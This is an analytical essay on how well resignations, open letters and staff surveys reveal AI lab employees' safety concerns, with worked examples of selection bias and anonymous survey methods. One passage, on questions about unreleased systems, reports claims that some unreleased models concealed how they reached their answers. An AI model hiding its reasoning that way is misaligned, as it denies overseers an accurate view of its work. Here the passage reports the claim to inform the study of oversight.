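People who resign differ from people who stay. In the assumed example half of the leavers were concerned, but that could happen at a lab where most people are not concerned. Suppose 250 of its 1,000 staff are concerned, and that 12% of the concerned leave in a year but only 4% of the rest. Thirty concerned people and thirty others leave. Without a non-disparagement clause, about twelve of the concerned leavers speak out, and probably none or one of the others. Concerned people are then a quarter of the staff, half of the leavers and about 95% of the people the public hears from.

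Fortune (2026) counted at least five prominent cases since 2023, including Coxon's, in which lab staff resigned over safety or issued collective statements. That is a very small number, and it could come from a workforce in which nearly everyone is frightened or from one in which very few people are.

The same problem applies to current employees who speak up. Five of the people on Zeteo's list were then working at OpenAI or Anthropic, which together employ roughly 9,300 people. If one in a hundred concerned employees was willing to post under their own name that week, about 500 were concerned, or 5%. If only one in a thousand was willing, about 5,000 were concerned, or more than half. The estimate depends entirely on how willing concerned employees were to post, which nobody knows.

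These warnings were also not independent of one another. Many came from people who work together, read the same forums and were replying to the same post. A second reply from a close colleague adds much less evidence than a second opinion from someone who had never heard of Coxon.

There is also a bias in who joins, since people may take jobs at a lab because they are worried about AI and want to make it safer. Coxon moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and says he had been reading about the dangers of AI since school. When such a person warns the public, the worry may come more from what they believed when they applied than from what they saw at work. In that case, outsiders give the warning extra weight for inside knowledge that had little to do with it.

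Hiring may also filter out the most alarmed people, since those who think building frontier models is too dangerous to take part in will mostly refuse the job. Labs could therefore employ many people who are worried enough to want to help but few who want the work stopped. The balance surely differs between companies, and Anthropic probably attracts more worried applicants than most because of its reputation.

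Worried people may also be more likely to stay. At Stanford, Coxon said he was unsure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. If most concerned staff thought this way, the leavers would be less concerned on average than their colleagues. For the same 1,000 staff, 250 of them concerned, if 4% of the concerned and 12% of the rest left in a year, ten concerned people and ninety others would go. Only a tenth of the leavers would be concerned, although nobody's opinion at the lab had changed.

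## What open letters and surveys of serving staff have found

Few people resign from a lab over safety, and they may not be typical of their colleagues. Two open letters and a handful of surveys have reached people who still work at the labs. Four of the five serving employees who signed the letter of June 2024 withheld their names. In July 2026 more than a thousand signed another, and about three-quarters of them gave their names. The 2024 letter made demands of the signers' own employers, while the 2026 letter made a request of the US government, so the difference in signatures is not a reliable measure of how much lab staff's worry changed.

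### "A Right to Warn", June 2024

Thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce its ban on criticism. They wrote that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share that information with governments. They said this left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They also said that whistleblower law does not cover dangers that break no law.

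The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise such concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
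4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. The signers accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until one did.

The third would also have changed a lot, because companies treat much more than trade secrets as confidential. Saunders, a signer who had left OpenAI, explained the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined a trade secret as information that would help another organisation copy the company's systems, and confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions. The third would therefore have let an employee tell the public that executives had overruled a safety team, which an ordinary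 confidentiality agreement forbids.

Five of the thirteen signers worked at a lab when they signed. Four were at OpenAI and stayed anonymous, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Six of the eight former employees also gave their names. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff, and nobody then working at Anthropic or Meta signed.

Serving staff were clearly more reluctant to be named, as one would expect if they feared for their jobs. But only thirteen people signed, nearly all of them from one company in an unusually bad month for it. Some former staff, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, had already criticised OpenAI in public, so they gave up little by signing.

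According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate is crucial", and the company had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee that included Sam Altman. OpenAI did not endorse the letter. A company hotline would satisfy only part of the letter's second principle, which also called for a route to regulators and an outside organisation.

Signing did not end the industry careers of at least three signers. The names of three of the seven who identified themselves in 2024 appear again on the 2026 letter, with Nanda at Google and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic. Saunders and Ziegler had both worked at OpenAI, so Anthropic was evidently willing to hire a rival's critics. This does not show whether OpenAI would have rehired them.

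### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The second letter appeared on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly do the research themselves.

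The signers wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signatories as it stood that evening, with 1,134 names, of which 267 were anonymous. The list gives an employer for anonymous signers too, so it is possible to count them by company. The last column uses figures by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signers that evening, when there were slightly more, with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

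| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Signers as a share of LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | No figure |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | No figure |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | About 4% of the three largest groups |

Trask's figures, reported in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, rely on rough headcounts. He put OpenAI at 10,473 people, more than twice the 4,000 or so on which The Wall Street Journal based its pay figures for 2025. If OpenAI still had 4,000 employees, more than 8% of them would have signed, nearly as high a share as at Anthropic. The company has surely grown since, so its real headcount is probably somewhere between the two estimates, and the apparent threefold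 difference in signing rates between the two labs may be much smaller.

The Google figure probably overstates support at DeepMind. Trask counted all the Google signers but seems to have divided by DeepMind's staff alone. The signers include a security chief at Google Cloud and engineers with no stated connection to DeepMind.

The letter kept gaining signatures. thezvi counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison gave 1,324 at the start of August. Nobody from xAI appears to have signed, which thezvi found conspicuous. Staff there may have been afraid, uninterested or not asked.

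### Who signed by name

Signers at Google were the most likely to stay anonymous, and about one in three did. This might be partly because some DeepMind staff in London were bound by a lifetime ban on criticism, but most of them seem not to have noticed the clause until October. Google also had not endorsed the letter, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta does not fit that explanation well. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's staff had more reason than most to hide their names, yet only 11 of the 62 who signed did. Perhaps those who feared their employer did not sign at all, in which case the share of anonymous signers would not include them.

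People also hide their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as fear of online harassment or a wish to keep politics away from family. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, a quarter of the signers were anonymous. If fear of their employer were the main reason, Anthropic should have had the lowest share of anonymous signers.

Many of the staff who later became known for criticising labs had signed the July list by name. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, Drake Thomas and Marcus Williams, who all spoke out after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, were on it. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori of DeepMind were too. Their later statements were more specific, but outsiders who counted them as new voices were partly counting the same people twice.

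Coxon signed by name, alongside his chief executive, six weeks before he left Anthropic. Accounts that he had never expressed his fears publicly before resigning are therefore slightly inaccurate, because he had already signed a mild version of them.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October, had also signed the letter by name, as had about 270 of their OpenAI colleagues, including the chief scientist and the chief research officer. The company backed the letter, and there is no sign that signing it counted against the three.

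### How endorsement changed the cost of signing

Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed it. OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need to pace AI progress at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so. The day after publication, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

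An employee who publicly agrees with the head of the company runs almost no risk, and at Anthropic, signing might have helped someone's standing. A signature there is therefore weaker evidence of serious worry than one of the anonymous OpenAI signatures from 2024.

A signature is weaker evidence of worry when the chief executive has signed than when signing is dangerous. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of a lab's staff are seriously worried. If signing is dangerous, perhaps 4% of the worried staff and 0.1% of the rest sign, so a signer is 98% likely to be worried. If the chief executive has signed, perhaps 15% of the worried staff and 5% of the rest sign. One in ten employees then signs, as at Anthropic, but a signer is only 75% likely to be worried. In both cases an outsider learns almost nothing from a missing signature, and in the second, someone who did not sign is still 47%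 likely to be worried.

The 1,134 people on the first day's list had signed by the time the letter came out or within hours of it, so many had committed themselves before the companies' public statements. They may not have known that the companies would endorse the letter. But a researcher who could see that Dario Amodei or Jakub Pachocki had signed would have had good reason to expect it. Nobody has published the order in which people signed, so it is unclear whether the senior people signed first.

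The organisers also seem to have focused on well-known people. thezvi noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. That fits Marks's later remark that senior staff are more concerned, but it would also have happened if the organisers had asked senior staff first. The roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees who did not sign include recruiters, salespeople and others who may never have heard of the letter.

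The companies could endorse the 2026 letter because its signers wanted a government to build something and asked nothing of the labs. The 2024 signers had wanted labs to give up control over what their staff disclose. Nolan describes the 2026 letter's wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggests this may have reflected an unsettled regulatory climate in Washington. An employee who thought their own lab was cutting corners could say so on the 2026 petition only in an optional comment.

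### What the signers disagreed about

Seventy signers left public comments, which differ so much that a signature alone is weak evidence of how worried a person is. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "insane and suicidal".

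Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt to pace AI would do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather someone planned it properly. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

The dangers they named also varied. Some wrote about AI that improves itself, others about cyberattacks, labour markets, or a few people gaining control of the technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer lab, warned that many proposals for a pause would themselves concentrate power. The petition does not show which of these risks staff rank highest, because they signed a single request and only 6% of signers commented.

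Few signers commented on their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that made catastrophe much more likely. Most others blamed competition, other countries or the industry as a whole. This is consistent with what serving staff say publicly elsewhere. The signers also had good reason to be tactful, since they were writing under their own names on a page their managers would read.

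Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the text progress but "a far cry from real candor". He thought the phrase "emerging risks" let readers picture models that hack other companies, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because plainer wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

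Both are probably right. A petition worded to fit a wider range of opinion attracts more signatures, but each signature reveals less about the signer's views. "Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence that many lab staff, including some of the most senior, take runaway AI development seriously enough to want a brake available, but it doesn't show how many of them would use the brake now.

Critics doubted the motives behind it. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who could at least try to stop, though he would answer that rivals would carry on. It doesn't apply to an engineer who has no say over the pace of development.

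### Surveys that reached lab staff

Unlike petitions, which count only people who agree with them, surveys can also count those who disagree, if they answer. Gladstone AI, which prepared a report on AI risk for the US State Department, asked lab staff for private estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what labs should do. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly polled people who publish AI research. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague.

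| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Could the employer see the answers? | About AI in general, or the respondent's own company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone, published March 2024 | AI experts at frontier labs | None, because the poll was informal | No. Gladstone withheld names and companies. | The estimates were about AI in general. Interviews also covered the person's own lab. |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society | 55% of 92 invited | Outside researchers collected them. | What labs in general should do |
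| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI research, some of them in industry | About 15% | Outside researchers collected them. | AI in general |
| Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 2025–26 | 18 and 16 of its own staff | None, because Anthropic chose whom to ask | Yes. Anthropic ran the surveys. | What Anthropic's own model could do |

### Gladstone's private estimates

Gladstone asked AI experts at frontier labs for private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. According to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone called the estimates informal and likely to be significantly biased.

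The range of 4% to 20% is a poor summary because it does not show how many people gave estimates or whether most were near the bottom. The wording is also loose. Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *On the Gladstone Report* that a catastrophe is very different from extinction. He would have found the range absurdly high for extinction in a single year. For a catastrophe, which he took to mean something like a thousand deaths or $200 billion of damage, his own estimate was near the low end.

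No such incident is known to have happened in 2024. That is weak evidence against the estimates, since even if 20% was correct, there was an 80% chance of no incident that year. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what some insiders were willing to say two years before the Hugging Face attack.

Gladstone's interviews are more useful than its percentages, because staff talked about their own employers. The company says in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) that it spoke to more than two hundred people over thirteen months, including cloud companies, safety organisations and officials in three countries. Only some of the interviewees were lab staff, and *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that these came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

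One person told Gladstone that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. A second person thought their lab had too few measures to contain an advanced AI system, although the lab expected to build one soon. Many technical staff thought their labs' security was inadequate to stop a determined thief. Leopold Aschenbrenner publicly made the same complaint about OpenAI's security only after the company had dismissed him.

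Employees rarely make these kinds of criticism under their own names, so the interviews are some evidence that serving staff say more about their employers when nobody can identify them. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of them had considered going public but concluded that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions. He did not mention non-disparagement clauses or stock in that explanation.

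Gladstone's sample leans towards worried employees, however. Harris described the project as "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs were on course to avoid catastrophe, and engineers without such doubts had no reason to contact it. He also told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that labs were increasingly hiring people more interested in advancing AI than in addressing its risks. If so, the worried people he met may have been a shrinking share of the workforce. Readers also have to trust Gladstone's selection of quotations. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the report's conclusions but thought that it would not persuade an informed sceptic.

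### Schuett and AI Impacts

Schuett and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with fifty statements about what companies building general AI should do. Ninety-eight percent at least somewhat agreed, for example, that labs should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. Respondents from the labs agreed slightly more strongly on average than those from universities and civil society.

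That result counts against the idea that working for a lab makes people hostile to oversight. It is weak evidence about whether they hold back criticism, because the researchers asked what labs should do, not whether the respondent's own lab was doing it. An employee could strongly support third-party audits while their own company allowed none, and the results would not show this. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and probably drew heavily on people who already worked on safety and policy. The survey dates from the spring of 2023, when labs could praise many of these practices with little consequence.

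In 2023 AI Impacts put a much broader question to a much larger group, people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Its survey the year before covered only two and drew 738 responses. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers people. The median was 10% for a differently worded question that mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions to measure such effects, and the doubling is a reason not to compare percentages from surveys that ask different questions.

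AI Impacts selected people by their publications, not by employer, so a lab researcher whose employer keeps the work secret would not have received an invitation. The headline figures also combine everyone in industry with a much larger group of academics. They are therefore a rough benchmark for AI researchers as a whole and do not measure opinion inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The 2023 results are also old for such a fast-changing field, and AI Impacts published a new edition in September 2026.

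Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questioned whether the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view. This could have happened through nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who don't answer a survey differ from those who do. Suppose 20% of AI researchers are seriously worried, and 25% of them answer but only 12.5% of the others do. The overall response rate would be 15%, as in the real survey, and a third of respondents would be seriously worried. The bias could equally run the other way if worried researchers found the exercise pointless, and a low response rate doesn't show which way it runs.

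### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document describing its tests and safety decisions. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Standard tests were becoming too easy to show whether a model had reached that point, so Anthropic also asked its staff.

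In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for programming, whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace a junior researcher, and none thought it could. In February 2026, none of 16 thought that Opus 4.6 could do so within three months, even with better supporting software. Some of the 16 had first given more favourable answers, but when Anthropic followed up, they said that they had meant an easier standard or had changed their minds.

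Asking again is a reasonable way to clear up a misunderstanding. But if a company goes back only to people whose answers would trigger stricter rules, it will correct errors in only one direction. Respondents would also know that the company could see their individual answers. They had little reason to be afraid, since the question was technical, but a "yes" might have delayed a product in which they and their colleagues held stock.

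The samples are also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 18 people at random and all of them had said no, up to 15% of staff could still have thought yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Heavy users know the model's failures better than a random sample would, so their judgment is more useful on the narrow question of what it can do.

These surveys did not ask whether respondents thought the model was safe to release or whether the company had tested it well enough. Anthropic has better access to its staff than anyone else who has surveyed them, and it could ask those questions. Its employees might not answer candidly unless they were sure that Anthropic could not trace their answers.

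## How to survey lab staff when answers may carry a cost

An outside pollster could ask lab staff questions that Anthropic's own surveys left out, such as whether the company had tested a model well enough before releasing it. Staff would still have reasons to be careful, so some would soften their answers and others would not respond. These two problems need different remedies.

### Which answers pressure distorts most

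Survey answers about general views on AI risk are probably the most reliable, because current staff already share those views openly. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. After Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). This suggests that private and public views on risk are similar, though the employee may have overestimated how many colleagues agreed.

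Any remaining distortion could make employees sound more or less worried than they are. At Anthropic, where the chief executive talks about catastrophe, employees who aren't worried may feel some pressure to sound worried. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has complained about talk of doom, worried employees may play down their concern.

Staff are more likely to hold back criticism of their own employer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented 22 cases of insiders raising concerns about AI companies, and the insider stayed anonymous in 16 of them. Criticizing the whole industry seems to be safer, even for people in senior positions. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that, in the week OpenAI appointed him to its nonprofit board, Paul Christiano said AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing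 control to an acceptable level.

Questions about unreleased systems are the hardest, because an honest answer may break a confidentiality agreement. In November 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes an unnamed researcher. A survey that offers only "yes", "no" and "don't know" will push people who know about such problems to answer "don't know".

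| Subject of the question | Likely error among people who answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes a catastrophe | Small, in either direction | Staff already discuss it publicly. |
| The respondent's own lab | Too little criticism | Fear for their job and unvested stock |
| Unreleased models | Too few problems reported, and many blanks | Confidentiality |
| Contract terms | Too few clauses reported | Some agreements are secret, and some people have forgotten what they signed. |

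Careless wording can distort survey results as much as respondents' fear. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). But the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so the 82% counts someone who didn't mention that a chatbot got dates wrong the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than staff at frontier labs.

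### People who do not answer

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, has 1,000 staff. A survey gets 300 answers, and 180 of those people (60%) are seriously concerned about the company. From the survey alone, the true share of all staff could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 700 are concerned, to 88%, if all of them are.

The 70-point gap between those limits is the share of people who did not answer. A bigger workforce with the same response rate would have the same limits, so having more respondents does not by itself narrow the gap. The latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers had 1,489 respondents, according to SMARTmania, but only about a tenth of those invited replied. Its median estimate for extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 10%, so about half of respondents gave at least that figure. Among everyone invited, the share who would have done so could be anywhere from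 5% to 95%.

The extremes are unlikely, and a modest assumption narrows the range a lot. If the concerned share among the 700 Larkfield staff who did not respond is within 20 points of the 60% found among respondents, the true figure is between 46% and 74%. The 20-point limit is hard to defend, though, because nonresponse bias can run in either direction.

Following up with a few of the people who didn't respond is better than making assumptions about all of them. The researchers could pick 50 of the 700 at random and try hard to reach each one. If 40 answer and 12 of those are concerned, then between 12 and 22 of the 50 are concerned, depending on the ten who didn't answer. Applying those proportions to all 700 puts the company-wide share between 35% and 49%. Sampling error adds about nine points of uncertainty at each end, but the range is still far narrower than 18% to 88%.

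### How an anonymous answer can identify someone

A survey that leaves out names can still identify the people who answer it. If Larkfield had 2,000 staff in 40 teams, with five levels of seniority, each combination of team and level would have ten people on average. Asking which of four years a person joined would cut the average to 2.5. A team may have only one person at the top level, in which case an answer marked "Larkfield, interpretability team, most senior level" would identify that person.

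The whole population is also small. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI founder Karl Koch guesses that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems.

Published totals can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a report shows that 6 of a team's 12 members distrust the company's leaders, and elsewhere that 5 of the 11 members below manager level do. Any reader can work out that the manager distrusts them too. Many researchers refuse to publish results for groups smaller than ten, but that rule would allow both figures. The rule also fails when a group is unanimous, since "all ten" reveals every answer.

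AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about their company's whistleblowing procedures. It also includes a former insider's claim that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the subject. Staff with such worries will not name their team in a survey about the company's conduct, and they may not open the survey at all.

### Randomised response

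A survey can also make each answer ambiguous, so that a leak would reveal little about anyone. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method in *Randomized Response* (1965). Suppose the sensitive view is "Larkfield released a model without testing it properly". Each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to choose which of two questions to answer. With probability p the question is whether they hold the view, and otherwise it is whether they do not hold it. The researcher sees only a "yes" or a "no", not which question it answers.

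The researcher can still work out the share of people who hold the view. Call that share π, and call the share who answer "yes" λ. The "yes" answers come from people who hold the view and got the first question, and from people who don't hold it and got the second:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 90 of 200 respondents answer "yes" and p = 0.75, λ is 0.45 and the estimate is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 40%. At 40%, 80 people hold the view, and the three-quarters of them who got the direct question, 60, say "yes". The other 120 don't hold it, and the quarter of them who got the reversed question, 30, also say "yes", which makes 90 in total.

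In this example, a manager who saw that an employee had answered "yes" could conclude only that there was a two-in-three chance that the employee held the view, up from 40% before seeing the answer. This protects the employee, but only partly. Setting p at 0.6 would reduce the chance to one in two.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1), where n is the number of respondents. Here it is about 7 points, compared with 3.5 for a direct question to the same 200 people. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 825 respondents. With 200, randomised response is more accurate only if fear shifts the direct estimate by more than about six points. At p = 0.6 the standard error rises to nearly 18 points, which is too large for most purposes.

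The method also depends on people following strange instructions. If a tenth of the 200 ignored the spinner and said "no" to be safe, the estimate would fall from 40% to 31%. Staff may also suspect that an online spinner records its result. The researchers could instead use a fact they don't know, for example by asking people to answer the reversed question if their mother's birthday is in January, February or March.

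Tests of randomised response are moderately encouraging. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) pooled studies that checked people's answers against records. People answered falsely about 38% of the time under randomised response and 42% of the time in ordinary face-to-face interviews, so most people who lie to an interviewer would probably still lie under randomised response.

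In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked Mississippi voters how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions badly understated the vote against the anti-abortion measure, and randomised response came much closer to the official count. But those voters were not risking their jobs, and none of this work tested engineers who know how much a website can record.

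### List experiments and questions about colleagues

In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them. The researcher gives a random half of the sample four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.3, about 40% of people hold the sensitive view.

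A list experiment is easier to follow than a spinner but much less precise, because the harmless statements add noise. With 200 respondents and four harmless statements that are each true of about half of them, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to 3.5 points would take around 3,700 respondents, nearly as many people as worked at OpenAI in 2025. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, so the harmless ones should include some that are rarely true of the same person.

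In the Mississippi study, the list experiment also did better than the direct question, though by less than randomised response did. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled thirty years of list experiments and found that fear or embarrassment usually shifted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. If the shift were that small at the labs, a list experiment at a single company would be too imprecise to detect it. The shift may be larger there, because few people in those experiments had millions of dollars depending on their employer's goodwill.

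A survey can also ask people what their colleagues believe, which lets them describe a problem without admitting to a view. But several people may report the same colleague. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys of scientific misconduct and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating or falsifying data, while 14% said they knew a colleague who had. Concealment probably explains some of that gap, but if one member of a ten-person team cheats, the other nine can all truthfully report it. A lab survey should therefore ask "how many of the people on your team think this?" rather than "do you know anyone who does?"

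People also tend to assume that others agree with them, especially if they talk mostly to people who do. The Anthropic employee who wrote "we've all been saying" this may have meant only the people in that chat. Answers about colleagues are most useful when compared with people's answers about themselves. If 20% of a team say they distrust their lab's testing, but the average member thinks half the team does, either staff are hiding their views from the survey or a vocal minority has given the team the wrong impression. Randomised response could help to show which explanation is right.

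### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

AIWI is running a survey of this kind in 2026, and its design involves several of these trade-offs. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI promises a report but is not known to have published results yet.

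AIWI's privacy terms are mostly good. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI stores contact details separately from answers and urges people to use a personal device and network, since employers can see what staff do on work ones. It also says it won't compare or rank companies, so respondents have one less reason to make their employer look better or worse. But this means outsiders won't learn whether staff at one lab have more trouble speaking up than staff at another.

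AIWI checks that respondents work at a lab in four ways. It recruits through what it calls verified entry points, so how someone was recruited gives a first indication of where they work. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and afterwards removes contradictory responses. The trivia should stop casual impostors, but someone who left a lab last month would pass. A cautious employee might also wonder whether internal trivia counts as confidential.

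On the page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but in its answer about checking employment it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". Both could be true if the promise covers only data that identifies a person, such as an IP address, and the monitoring covers how long someone spent on each page. AIWI does not explain the difference, and the people it most wants to reach are likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

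The privacy of a survey on LimeSurvey, a widely used survey tool, depends on who runs it, so AIWI's use of the tool does not by itself show how private its survey is. Utrecht University's *LimeSurvey Privacy Statement* allows the university's own installation to collect IP addresses and browser information. Weizenbaum Institute's *Privacy Policy* leaves the use of cookies to whoever creates each survey. Neither document describes AIWI's settings.

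Even a harmless-looking timestamp can identify someone when combined with other records. If an employee ignored the advice and opened the survey at work, Larkfield's network log might show a visit to the page at 14:03. If AIWI's data later leaked and showed one Larkfield response that began at 14:03, the company would know who sent it. AIWI could reassure people by listing exactly what it stores, rounding times to the day and stating when it deletes them.

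AIWI's earlier survey, which was still running in August 2025, shows the limits of recruiting through a network. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI had sent a separate link to people at each company and later added a public one. A separate link identifies the employer even if respondents skip the question about where they work. About half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. At companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% of respondents didn't know it existed. No respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them.

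Koch gave these figures without saying how many people had answered. The respondents had agreed to fill in a whistleblowing group's survey, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. If anything, that makes the 55% more striking, since less interested staff would be even less likely to know their company's policy. The same selection makes the distrust of government harder to interpret, because people who already trust regulators have less need of a group like AIWI.

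### A design that would measure the pressure

A better survey would start from a list of people, so that researchers know how many did not answer. They could build the list from public professional profiles, as Andrew Trask did when he estimated the labs' headcounts, and draw a random sample of current staff and of people who left in the past three years. Profiles miss some staff and list others wrongly, but researchers who share a survey through an open link don't know what population it reached.

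One organisation should send a single-use code to each person on the survey list, and a second, independent organisation should collect the answers and check only that each code is valid. This would confirm that respondents were on the list without asking them questions that only staff could answer. Nobody could connect an answer to a name unless the two organisations combined their records, either by choice or because a court forced them to.

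Surveys should ask former staff the same questions about their time at the lab, and ask why they left. Researchers could then compare current staff with people who left for a better offer or to move abroad. Those people are probably more like current staff than people who resigned in protest are.

| What to ask | How to ask it |
|---|---|
| The chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and which danger is most serious | Directly, defining "catastrophe" in the question |
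| Whether the respondent's own lab tested its latest released model well enough | Directly for a random half, and by randomised response for the other half |
| Whether they have signed a ban on criticising the company | Directly, with "not sure" and "I can't say" as options |
| Unvested equity, and vested equity they still hold | In three or four broad bands |
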